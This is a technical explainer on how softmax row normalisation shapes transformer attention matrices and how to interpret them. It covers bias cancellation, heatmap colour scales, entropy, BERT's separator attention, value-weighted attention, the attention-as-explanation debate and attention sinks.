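# Reading attention patterns in transformers, and what row normalisation does to them

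## How an attention matrix is computed and what its rows can show

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all large language models are transformers. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and does most of its computation on each vector separately. Attention moves information between these vectors by taking weighted averages. The weights form a square table called the attention matrix, with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it.

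Researchers have published attention matrices as images since the first transformer paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) included some examples and remarked that many of the patterns seemed related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Every row of the matrix has to sum to one, so each weight is a share of a fixed total and depends on everything else in the row. A bright cell therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one word matters to another, and some of the bands that stand out in these images are due in large part to this rule.

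### From tokens to weights

The vector that a transformer keeps at each position is a running sum. It starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token, and each layer reads it through a linear projection and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, with residual vectors of 512 numbers and 64 numbers per head. They describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals running each head alone and adding up the outputs, so it makes sense to discuss the pattern of a single head.

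Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the residual vector at position i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what the head copies. The attention score of query position i for key position j is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length d:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

A function called softmax then converts the scores in a row into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentiated scores in the same row:

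A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The sum underneath is called the softmax denominator, and the whole step is called row normalisation. If we stack all queries in a matrix Q and all keys in a matrix K, both lines can be written as A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the softmax is applied to each row separately.

How sharp a row looks depends on the overall size of the scores as well as their order, so dividing the scores by √d changes the picture considerably. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, the standard deviation is 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. After division by √64, the same gap is 1 and the ratio is about 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

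What the head computes at position i is the weighted average of the values:

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

A further learned matrix maps r_i back into the residual stream. Since the weights are never negative and sum to one, r_i is a convex combination of the value vectors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes this as interpolation without extrapolation, because the result can't leave the region that the values enclose. r_i also can't be longer than the longest value vector, and a large weight on a very short value vector adds little to it.

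Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs a transformer made only of attention layers, saves every attention matrix, then runs the model again with those matrices held fixed. On the second run, the model's output is a linear function of its input tokens. Apart from some normalisation of the residual stream, the only non-linear step in such a model is the one that turns scores into weights.

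Language models that predict the next token also need a causal mask, which prevents each position from drawing on later tokens. Without it, a position would copy the token it is meant to predict. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that their exponentials are zero. Because the mask is applied before normalisation, the weights in row i sum to one over positions 1 to i. Row 1 has only one permitted cell, so that cell has weight 1 in every head on every text. In models without the mask, each row spans the whole input.

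In the usual heatmap, each row is a query position and each column is a key position, and under a causal mask the upper right triangle is blank. A row shows where one position draws its information from. A column shows which positions draw on one token, and its weights don't have to add up to any fixed total. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) takes the softmax down the columns instead, which swaps the roles of rows and columns in everything below. It helps to check whether the rows or the columns sum to one before interpreting a published matrix.

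### One row, worked through

Take a row with three permitted positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.1, and dividing gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Here is the same row with three different changes to its scores:

| Scores | Softmax denominator | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 11.1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 7, 6, 5 (5 added to each) | 1,648.5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
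| 2, 1, 3 (third score raised) | 30.2 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 |
| 4, 2, 0 (each score doubled) | 63.0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |

Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number. Doubling the scores keeps the weights in the same order but concentrates more of the total on the largest ones.

The third line causes misreadings. Only the third score has changed, from 0 to 3. The first score is still 2, but its weight has dropped from 0.665 to 0.245. Someone comparing the two pictures would see the first token fade and might wrongly conclude that the query now matches it less. Elhage and colleagues note in passing that a weight is technically a function of all the source tokens, because each contributes to the denominator.

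Something does survive the change, though. The first weight is 2.72 times the second in both cases, because the two scores still differ by 1. In general the denominator drops out of any ratio within a row:

log(A_ij / A_ik) = s_ij − s_ik

So a reader who has just the attention matrix can recover only the differences between scores in the same row, not the scores themselves.

### Terms that cancel and terms that make bands

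If part of the score depends only on the query, it adds the same amount r_i to every cell of row i. The factor exp(r_i) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. A term that is constant along a row therefore changes neither the attention matrix nor the head's output. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states this as a theorem and concludes that differences in scores fully determine attention.

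Real models contain such terms. Many transformers add a fixed learned vector, a bias, to every query, key and value. Writing b_Q and b_K for the query and key biases and leaving out the scaling, the score expands into four parts:

(q_i + b_Q) · (k_j + b_K) = q_i · k_j + q_i · b_K + b_Q · k_j + b_Q · b_K

Both parts that contain the key bias b_K are the same for every column j, so they cancel. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and tested it on versions of the language model RoBERTa-large trained for classification. They replaced the biases in every attention layer with random numbers between −5 and 5. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy stayed at 0.9644 with random key biases and fell to 0.7007 with random query biases. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence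 follows from another, accuracy stayed at 0.9060 with random key biases and fell to 0.4101 with random query biases.

Namazifar and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch without key biases, and its average test loss was 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 with them. Overwriting the key biases in the models they tested changed the final vectors by up to about 0.0001, which they attributed to rounding.

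Row normalisation also means that the value bias b_V passes through in full at every position, whatever the attention pattern. The weights in each row sum to one, so averaging v_j + b_V over the row gives r_i + b_V. Randomising b_V reduced SST-2 accuracy to 0.4908, about chance for a task with two answers.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* extends the claim about key biases to any softmax attention head, which is a little too broad. The bias cancels only if it enters the score as in the expansion above. Models that use rotary position encoding, for example, add the bias to each key and then rotate the key by an angle that depends on its position. The key bias then contributes a different amount in each column and no longer cancels.

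The remaining part, b_Q · k_j, depends on the key position but not on the query. Any term of this kind, written c_j, adds the same amount to every score in column j, so before normalisation it multiplies every cell in that column by exp(c_j). If c_j is large compared with the rest of the score, the column gets a heavy weight in row after row, which appears as a vertical band in the picture. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* shows that, in layers that don't normalise their inputs, a direction in the residual stream with the same value at every position can have the same effect without a query bias.

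Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which treat the patches of an image as tokens. In a small vision transformer, attention in the early layers was mostly near the diagonal, while in the last layers it was concentrated in a few vertical lines. They then added an explicit column term to every head, computed from the key token's vector alone, and continued training. Across 200 images, the learned term correlated with the average query-key score of its column at about 0.5 in early layers and about 0.98 in the final ones, although the training objective did not explicitly reward this match.

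The correlation comes from a model that had been given a slot for column terms, so by itself it doesn't measure how large those terms were before the slot was added. But the original model already had the vertical lines. Herr and colleagues also found that, in the final layers, choosing one set of columns for all queries worked almost as well as choosing a separate set for each. These are image models without a causal mask, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to language models.

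With a causal mask, a constant column term produces a vertical band that fades down the matrix. Suppose the first token has a score of 3 in every row and all other tokens have a score of 0. The first weight in row i is then e³/(e³ + i − 1), which is 0.95 in row 2, 0.69 in row 10 and 0.17 in row 100. The weight falls because each later row has more tokens in the denominator, while the first token's score stays the same. The best-known vertical band in language models, the attention sink at the first token, has its own section below.

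Two other simple kinds of score also produce bands. If the score depends only on the distance i − j, the matrix shows stripes parallel to the main diagonal. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads like this in their one-layer models, including one that attends to either the present token or the one before it. If the score is constant along a row, softmax cancels it, as described earlier, and the row is a uniform band.

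Heads usually mix all of these with a part that depends on the particular pair of tokens. If the matrix has no mask, taking the logarithm of every weight, subtracting each row's mean, and averaging down each column recovers the column terms up to one shared constant, but the row terms cannot be recovered from the weights.

Weights in different rows are not on one scale of relevance, because each row is normalised by its own denominator, which the attention plot doesn't show. Two query positions can both give token 4 a weight of 0.5 even if its score is 9 in one row and −9 in the other. This happens when one other token in each row has the same score as token 4 and the rest score far lower.

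Raw scores aren't comparable between rows either, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change what the model does. When Elhage and colleagues tabulated scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, they wrote that entries for different queries weren't comparable and that they saw no clearly right way to normalise them. The relative weight a query gives to two tokens can be compared between rows, because the row's denominator cancels in the ratio. If log(A_ij/A_ik) is larger in one row than in another, the first row's query gives token j more weight relative to token k.

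### How a band comes to look uniform

The causal mask leaves i permitted positions in row i, so if their scores are all equal, each position gets a weight of exactly 1/i. The weights and the head's output are the same whether the scores are all 10 or all −10. If we read a score as a measure of fit, everything is relevant in the first case and nothing is in the second, but the weights are identical. A row of weights can't show that nothing in the text fits, because the weights must always sum to one.

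A row can be nearly uniform without its scores being exactly equal. If all scores in a row lie within an amount δ of each other, every weight lies between exp(−δ)/i and exp(δ)/i. For δ = 0.1, that is within about 11 per cent of the even share, 1/i. Scores can be this close because the query is close to the zero vector, because the keys are nearly alike, or because the keys differ only in directions perpendicular to the query. The attention matrix alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

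The value 1/i is also the natural baseline for judging a single weight. A weight of 0.05 is exactly the even share in row 20, but fifty times the even share in row 1,000. Under a causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a first row of 1, a second row of 0.5 and 0.5, and a third row of three cells at 0.33. By row 100, every cell is at 0.01. On a linear colour scale, this looks like a bright corner at the top left above a large dark area, which readers can easily mistake for a head that does nothing except at the start of the text.

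Near-identical keys make each row flat, but people may also call the pattern produced by near-identical queries uniform. If q_i and q_l are almost the same vector, their scores for every key are almost the same, and so are their rows, except that the later row also spreads its weight over extra columns. The matrix then shows vertical stripes, though any single row may still be sharply peaked. A description of a band as "uniform" ought to make clear whether the weights are similar within each row or from one row to the next.

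Averaging over heads can also make attention look more even than it is. If three heads each put all their weight on a different one of three tokens, their mean is an exactly even row, although none of the heads spreads its attention. Published heatmaps often show such means. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), which proposes a modified softmax, illustrates its method with one layer's attention averaged over heads, and shows only the first 30 by 30 tokens for readability. Its analysis uses sequences of about a thousand tokens, so this block covers less than a thousandth of the matrix. The block also comes from the rows where the even share is largest.

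*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) shows a 257 by 257 attention matrix, again averaged over heads. To make the matrix legible, the figure reorders the tokens, enlarges a few of interest and includes only a sample of the rest. These choices are sensible and the caption explains them, but the width of a band does not show how many tokens it contains.

### What the colour scale adds

The rule a heatmap uses to turn weights into colours can make a band appear or disappear. A common rule rescales the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. *MINT* (2025), a paper on hallucination in models that handle both images and text, does this before overlaying a row of weights on the picture in colour. If a hundred image patches all have weights between 0.0099 and 0.0101, the row is practically flat, but after rescaling it runs from the darkest colour to the brightest.

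*A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) plotted the attention of two medical image models over the same tissue slides, using a shared colour scale so that equal colours meant equal weights. On that scale, one model's attention often looked diffuse and close to uniform.

The opposite problem arises when a single column is very heavy. If one token takes 0.9 of a row and 99 others share the remaining 0.1, those others average about 0.001 each. A linear colour scale shows them all as black, whatever structure they have. *LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025) therefore shows a matrix both with and without its heaviest column. In another view, it rescales each column separately to run from 0 to 1 and applies a gamma transformation, which brings out faint differences. This makes it easier to see which positions attend most to a given token. But a column with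 weights from 0.001 to 0.002 then uses the same range of colours as one with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, so colours can't be compared along a row.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that raw attention matrices gave distorted pictures because their values span a very wide range, so it took logarithms, cut off everything below a floor and rescaled the rest. The log of a weight is the score minus the log of the row's denominator, so within a row, differences in colour above the floor correspond to differences in score. But the log scale also makes small weights look important. If the floor were at −7, a weight of 0.03 would appear at half brightness, compared with 3% on a linear scale from 0 to 1.

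### Entropy as a measure of spread

A number that doesn't depend on colours is the entropy of the row:

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij log A_ij

A row's entropy is zero when one position has all the weight. Under the causal mask, row i covers i positions, and its entropy reaches its maximum, log i, when each has weight 1/i. The worked row with weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has an entropy of 0.83 (in natural logarithms), against a maximum of log 3 = 1.10. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of positions, here 2.3 out of 3.

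The maximum entropy of row i is log i, which grows from 2.3 in row 10 to 6.9 in row 1,000. A head that attends evenly in every row therefore has rising entropy from top to bottom, so comparisons between rows need to divide by log i or at least take it into account. Averaging the matrices and then computing the entropy can also give a different result from averaging the entropies. The three one-token heads from before each have an entropy of 0, but their averaged row has an entropy of log 3.

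Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight. The rows (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and (0.245, 0.090, 0.665) have the same entropy, though their largest weights are on different tokens. Rows with very different shapes can also have nearly the same entropy. If the first token in a row of 1,000 positions has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, the row's entropy is 4.15, or 60 per cent of the maximum, and its effective number of positions is about 63. A row with its weight spread evenly over 63 tokens and none on the others has practically the same entropy.

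## BERT's attention to separator tokens

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer without a causal mask. Much of the early work on reading attention patterns used it. During training it learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another in the source text. Its input therefore includes tokens that don't stand for words, with a classification token (CLS) at the start and a separator token (SEP) at the end of each passage.

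In BERT's middle layers, separator tokens receive more than half of all attention. Researchers first asked whether this attention did anything, and then argued about whether attention weights can explain a model's output at all. Nearly all of this research dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns models that are small by current standards, although some later work still uses the methods.

### The separator bands

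In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the base-sized English BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 random stretches of Wikipedia. Each input held two consecutive paragraphs, up to 128 tokens in total, with one separator between them and another at the end. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would get 1/64 of it, so they received more than thirty times that share.

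Early heads attend most to CLS, middle heads to the separators, and deep heads to full stops and commas. CLS and the separators appear in every input and training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the". Clark and colleagues suggested that this might be why BERT treats these tokens differently. They saw a similar pattern in a version of BERT trained on lower-cased text, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run.

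A moderate difference in scores is enough to produce a band like this. If the other 126 tokens in a row have the same score, the two separators receive half the attention weight once their scores are about 4.14 higher, because 2 × exp(4.14) is roughly 126.

Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They pointed to heads with a recognisable grammatical function. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. The most-attended word was the correct verb for 86.8 per cent of direct objects in a newspaper corpus, compared with 40.0 per cent for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator in this head. Row normalisation helps explain this, since a head with nothing to link still has to place a total weight of 1 somewhere.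 The separator doesn't seem to gather a summary of its passage for other heads to read. If it did, its own rows should spread over the passage, but more than 90 per cent of their weight goes to the two separators.

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's hidden-word loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separators also becomes high, the gradients for the weights on separators are very small. They took this to mean that attending more or less to the separator doesn't substantially change BERT's output.

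This supports the no-op reading, but a gradient only describes small changes, and here the separators often receive most of the attention weight in a row. The gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone. In the model, any weight taken from the separator has to go to other tokens, and the effect depends on what those tokens contribute. The test therefore suggests that the separator contributes little, but not that the head could move the same weight elsewhere without harm.

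Some heads have no such band. Nine put more than half of their attention on the token just before or just after the query position. Others, mostly in the lower layers, attend very broadly and typically give no single word more than 10 per cent. Clark and colleagues described the output of these heads as roughly a bag of vectors, meaning an average over the sentence. Their attention need not be uniform, though, since a row could meet the 10 per cent limit with all its weight on ten words.

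The CLS token's rows are also broad in the last layer, with an average entropy of 3.89, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. BERT uses the final CLS vector to judge whether the two passages belong together, so it makes sense for that position to collect information from the whole input.

### Weighting attention by the length of what it moves

How can a head give a token half its attention and take almost nothing from it? Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the vectors that the weights multiply. Because multiplication by the head's output matrix W_O is linear, one can apply it to each value vector before taking the weighted average:

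y_i = (Σ_j A_ij v_j) W_O = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the vector that enters the layer at position j, and f(x_j) is what the head would output if it gave position j all of its attention. Token j contributes A_ij f(x_j) to the output, and the length of that vector, A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, is the value-weighted attention. The attention matrix shows only the weights A_ij, and a token with a larger weight can contribute less. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.2.

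Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length ‖f(x)‖ in BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia inputs from Clark and colleagues. In an average head, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was 22 per cent of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separators, CLS and punctuation again had large attention weights, but their value-weighted contributions were generally small.

Attention weight and vector length partly offset each other. For the separators, their rank correlation was −0.69, so the vector tends to be short where the weight is high. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

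Short vectors also help to explain the small gradients. The gradient with respect to A_ij is the dot product of f(x_j) with the gradient at the head's output, so it is small whenever f(x_j) is short. Both findings support the no-op reading, but they aren't fully independent evidence for it.

Common words generally have short vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, rank correlated at 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their vectors, an effect that would be almost invisible in a plot of the weights.

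Row normalisation complicates the interpretation of the length ‖f(x_j)‖. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the value bias reaches the output in full whatever the attention pattern. Moving the bias out of f and into a constant added after the head would leave the model's computation unchanged but change every ‖f(x_j)‖. Kobayashi and colleagues include the bias in f, so their measure includes a share of this constant in each token's contribution.

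Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a task with known answers. A translation model attends from the words it is writing to the words of the source sentence, so its attention can be used to match each translated word to a source word. They trained a German-to-English transformer five times, picked the source word with the largest weight or the largest value-weighted contribution, and compared the result with reference alignments. For each translated word, they tried both the row of the attention matrix from the step that produces the word and the row from the next step, when the model reads that word as input.

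| Alignment error in the best layer (lower is better) | Attention weight | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Row that produces the word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Row that reads the word as input | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Two programs built for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Value-weighting helped because tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker received large weights but had short vectors. Choosing the right row helped more, reducing the error by 17.9 points with plain weights, while value-weighting reduced it by a further 4.8. The choice of layer also mattered, since the average error over all layers was above 60 with every method.

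### Counting the rest of the layer

Value-weighted attention still covers only the attention heads' output. BERT then adds the vector that was already at the position (the residual connection) and applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) includes both steps in its analysis.

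Layer normalisation looks as if it would prevent a split into contributions, because it isn't linear. But the standard deviation is a single number computed from the complete sum. Once that number is known, the remaining steps can be applied to each term separately, and the results add up exactly to the output, apart from a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues then grouped the terms by whether they came from other positions or from the position itself, and defined a mixing ratio:

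mixing ratio = ‖from other positions‖ / (‖from other positions‖ + ‖from the same position‖)

They compared several versions of this ratio, including an earlier method that assumed attention and the residual connection had equal shares. RoBERTa is a later model of the same kind as BERT.

| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
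| Value-weighted attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, equal share assumed for the residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Value-weighted attention and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When everything that contributes to a token's vector is counted, other tokens account for less than a fifth of it on average at each layer, although the attention matrices alone would suggest that they account for almost all of it. The share is higher for hidden words, where BERT needs context most, at 19 to 30 per cent in the middle and later layers. It also depends on model size, from 37 per cent in the smallest BERT to 15 per cent in the large one. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that the small contribution from other tokens might explain why earlier studies could replace the learned patterns of many heads with uniform ones and lose little performance.

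The mixing ratio describes one attention block and leaves out the feed-forward step that follows it. Small amounts of mixing can also build up over twelve layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each later vector in BERT. The median share of a position's own input token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. These shares look low beside the 2021 results partly because the 2019 paper added up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, whereas the mixing ratio takes the length of their vector sum, in which opposing vectors cancel.

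A trained linear map and a nearest-neighbour search could recover the original token from its last-layer vector 93 per cent of the time. The word above a column in a deep layer is therefore still a reasonable label, but the vector at that position also contains information from much of the passage, so attention to the column may reflect that information as well as the word.

### Different weights with the same output

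Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. Suppose, for example, that a head outputs a single number and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Any attention row of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t) then gives an output of 1. With t = 0.01, the middle token has 98 per cent of the weight. With t = 1/3, the row is uniform, and with t = 0.49, the middle token has only 2 per cent. Later parts of the model can't distinguish these rows, because the head's output is the same.

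In BERT-base each head has 64 dimensions, so the vectors f(x_j) span at most 64 dimensions. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors are linear combinations of others. Let T be the matrix whose rows are these vectors. A change Δ to one row of attention weights leaves the output the same if ΔT = 0. For the new row to be a valid set of attention weights, the entries of Δ must also sum to zero and no weight may become negative.

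The first two requirements remove at most 65 dimensions, so a text of n tokens leaves at least n − 65 dimensions of possible changes, or at least 63 for a 128-token input. The third requirement only limits the size of these changes, because softmax weights are always positive and a small enough change keeps them positive. The possible changes are smaller if one token has nearly all the weight, since the other weights can't decrease much.

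Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. It is identical to the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and its correlation with them falls as texts get longer. When they used effective attention on the data from Clark and colleagues, the separator peak in the middle layers and the sharp punctuation peak in layers 10 to 12 both disappeared.

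Unlike ordinary attention weights, effective attention weights can be negative and needn't sum to one across a row, so they can't be read as shares. Kobayashi and colleagues also objected that effective attention depends on the length of the text and reflects only whether a weight cancels, while their own measure works at any length and includes the size of each contribution.

The proof shows that we can't tell from a head's output alone which tokens it attended to, or claim that the output required the particular attention pattern that produced it. The recorded weights still aren't arbitrary, because the queries and keys determine every weight for a given model and text. The attention matrix correctly records what the head computed.

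The head may also be unable to produce the alternative rows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) pointed out that Brunner and colleagues had considered only the averaging step, not the step that computes the weights, and argued that the size of the key vectors also matters. With the keys fixed, all the scores in a row depend on the 64 numbers in the query, so in a long text most conceivable rows cannot be produced by any query. Two patterns that give the same output on one text will also usually give different outputs on another, because the value vectors differ.

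### The dispute over attention as explanation

A related argument from the same period concerned a different kind of model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state at each word. Their networks read each text in both directions. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states, and a final layer made the prediction. Each text had just one row of attention weights, with no stack of layers and heads. People often showed such rows as heatmaps over the words and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

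Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this were right, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and with the change in the output when the word is left out. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across their classification, question-answering and inference tasks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49. In simpler models that processed each word without its context, it was 0.50 to 0.79. This fits with the mixing described above, because a recurrent state already contains information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that state isn't just a weight on one word.

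Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to lead to different predictions. Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely moved, even though one word had held a large weight. They then looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was almost the same.

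Changing a model's attention sometimes did change its prediction. This happened when the model correctly found evidence of diabetes in a hospital record, probably because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients aren't a ground truth, and that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but argued that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them, then chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other set of weights gives the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

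Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions with uniform weights. On two news-classification tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect) fell by less than 0.01. They left those tasks out of the rest of their analysis, because attention can hardly explain a model's predictions if the model does about as well without it. One of the two tasks, separating hockey posts from baseball posts, had given Jain and Wallace some of their lowest correlations.

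Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while moving their attention away from the original weights. This is a harder test, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. On all four remaining tasks, they still found models whose F1 scores matched the originals and whose attention differed by more than 0.4 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that alternatives exist, but their text-by-text search overstated how far attention could move without changing the predictions.

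Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and averages the results with weights fixed in advance. The table gives its F1 scores with uniform weights, weights from the original recurrent model, and weights from an adversarial model trained to attend elsewhere.

| Task | Uniform weights | Original weights | Adversarial weights |
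|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights beat uniform ones every time, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights did much worse, except on the anaemia task. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair, since that adversarial model was more extreme and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. The film reviews give a cleaner comparison, because the adversarial model itself scored 0.905 there, but the simpler network did poorly with its weights.

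Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation gives a person a sensible reason for the prediction, and a faithful one describes what actually produced it. Their results suggest that attention can be a plausible explanation, but give little support for treating it as the one faithful account.

The correlation results are also hard to interpret on their own. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared a range of explanation methods, including attention, and found that they tend to disagree. A low correlation with attention could therefore reflect a problem with either measure. Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leaving words out agreed more with each other than with attention, but agreement between two methods doesn't prove that both are right.

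### What later work kept

Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations, but test them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute and uses attention over the sentences of a legal case to explain its model's predictions. It then removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change. This tests the highlighted sentences directly and doesn't require the attention pattern to be unique.

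*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) replaces effective attention with a version called efficient attention, which is also meant to make the weights identifiable but keeps each row a probability distribution.

Value-weighting is also used on newer language models. A survey of 67 models, discussed under column totals, weights attention by value length. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) uses value-weighting to find statements in generated text that have no basis in the source material. The attention matrices come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a causal mask, so row i spreads its attention over i tokens. The paper multiplies each weight in row i by i, which is the same as dividing it by 1/i, the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. A separate classifier uses statistics of these weights to label each token.

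Ogasa and Arase ran the classifier with plain and with value-weighted attention. Value-weighting raised the F1 score from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries, made almost no difference on text generated from data (55.3 and 55.2), and lowered it from 56.3 to 55.6 on question answering. A classifier can learn to discount heads or tokens that carry little information, so these small differences are better evidence of how much value-weighting helps prediction than of how well it describes the model. Value-weighting matters more for someone reading a single heatmap, especially in models with a causal mask, where the first token usually receives the most attention.

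## Heavy attention to the first token in language models

In language models with a causal mask, the most common vertical band is the first column. Many models put a special "beginning of sequence" (BOS) token first, but the band also appears when the first token is an ordinary word. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt.

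This raises two separate questions: why a model gives any token so much weight whatever the text is about, and why that token is usually the first.

### The experiment that named the sink

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run language models on endless streams of text. A model generating text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts better.

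| Tokens kept in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model broke down as soon as the first tokens left the cache. Row normalisation explains how this can happen. If the first token receives 0.8 of the attention weight in a row, deleting it removes four fifths of the softmax denominator, and every remaining weight becomes five times as large. Xiao and colleagues called such heavily attended tokens attention sinks.

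Removing the initial tokens hurt some models far more than others. Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90 without them and 12.12 with one. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,359.95 without them, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models used several sinks because their training samples hadn't all begun with the same token. When they trained a small model with a learned placeholder token at the start of every sample, keeping that single token was enough.

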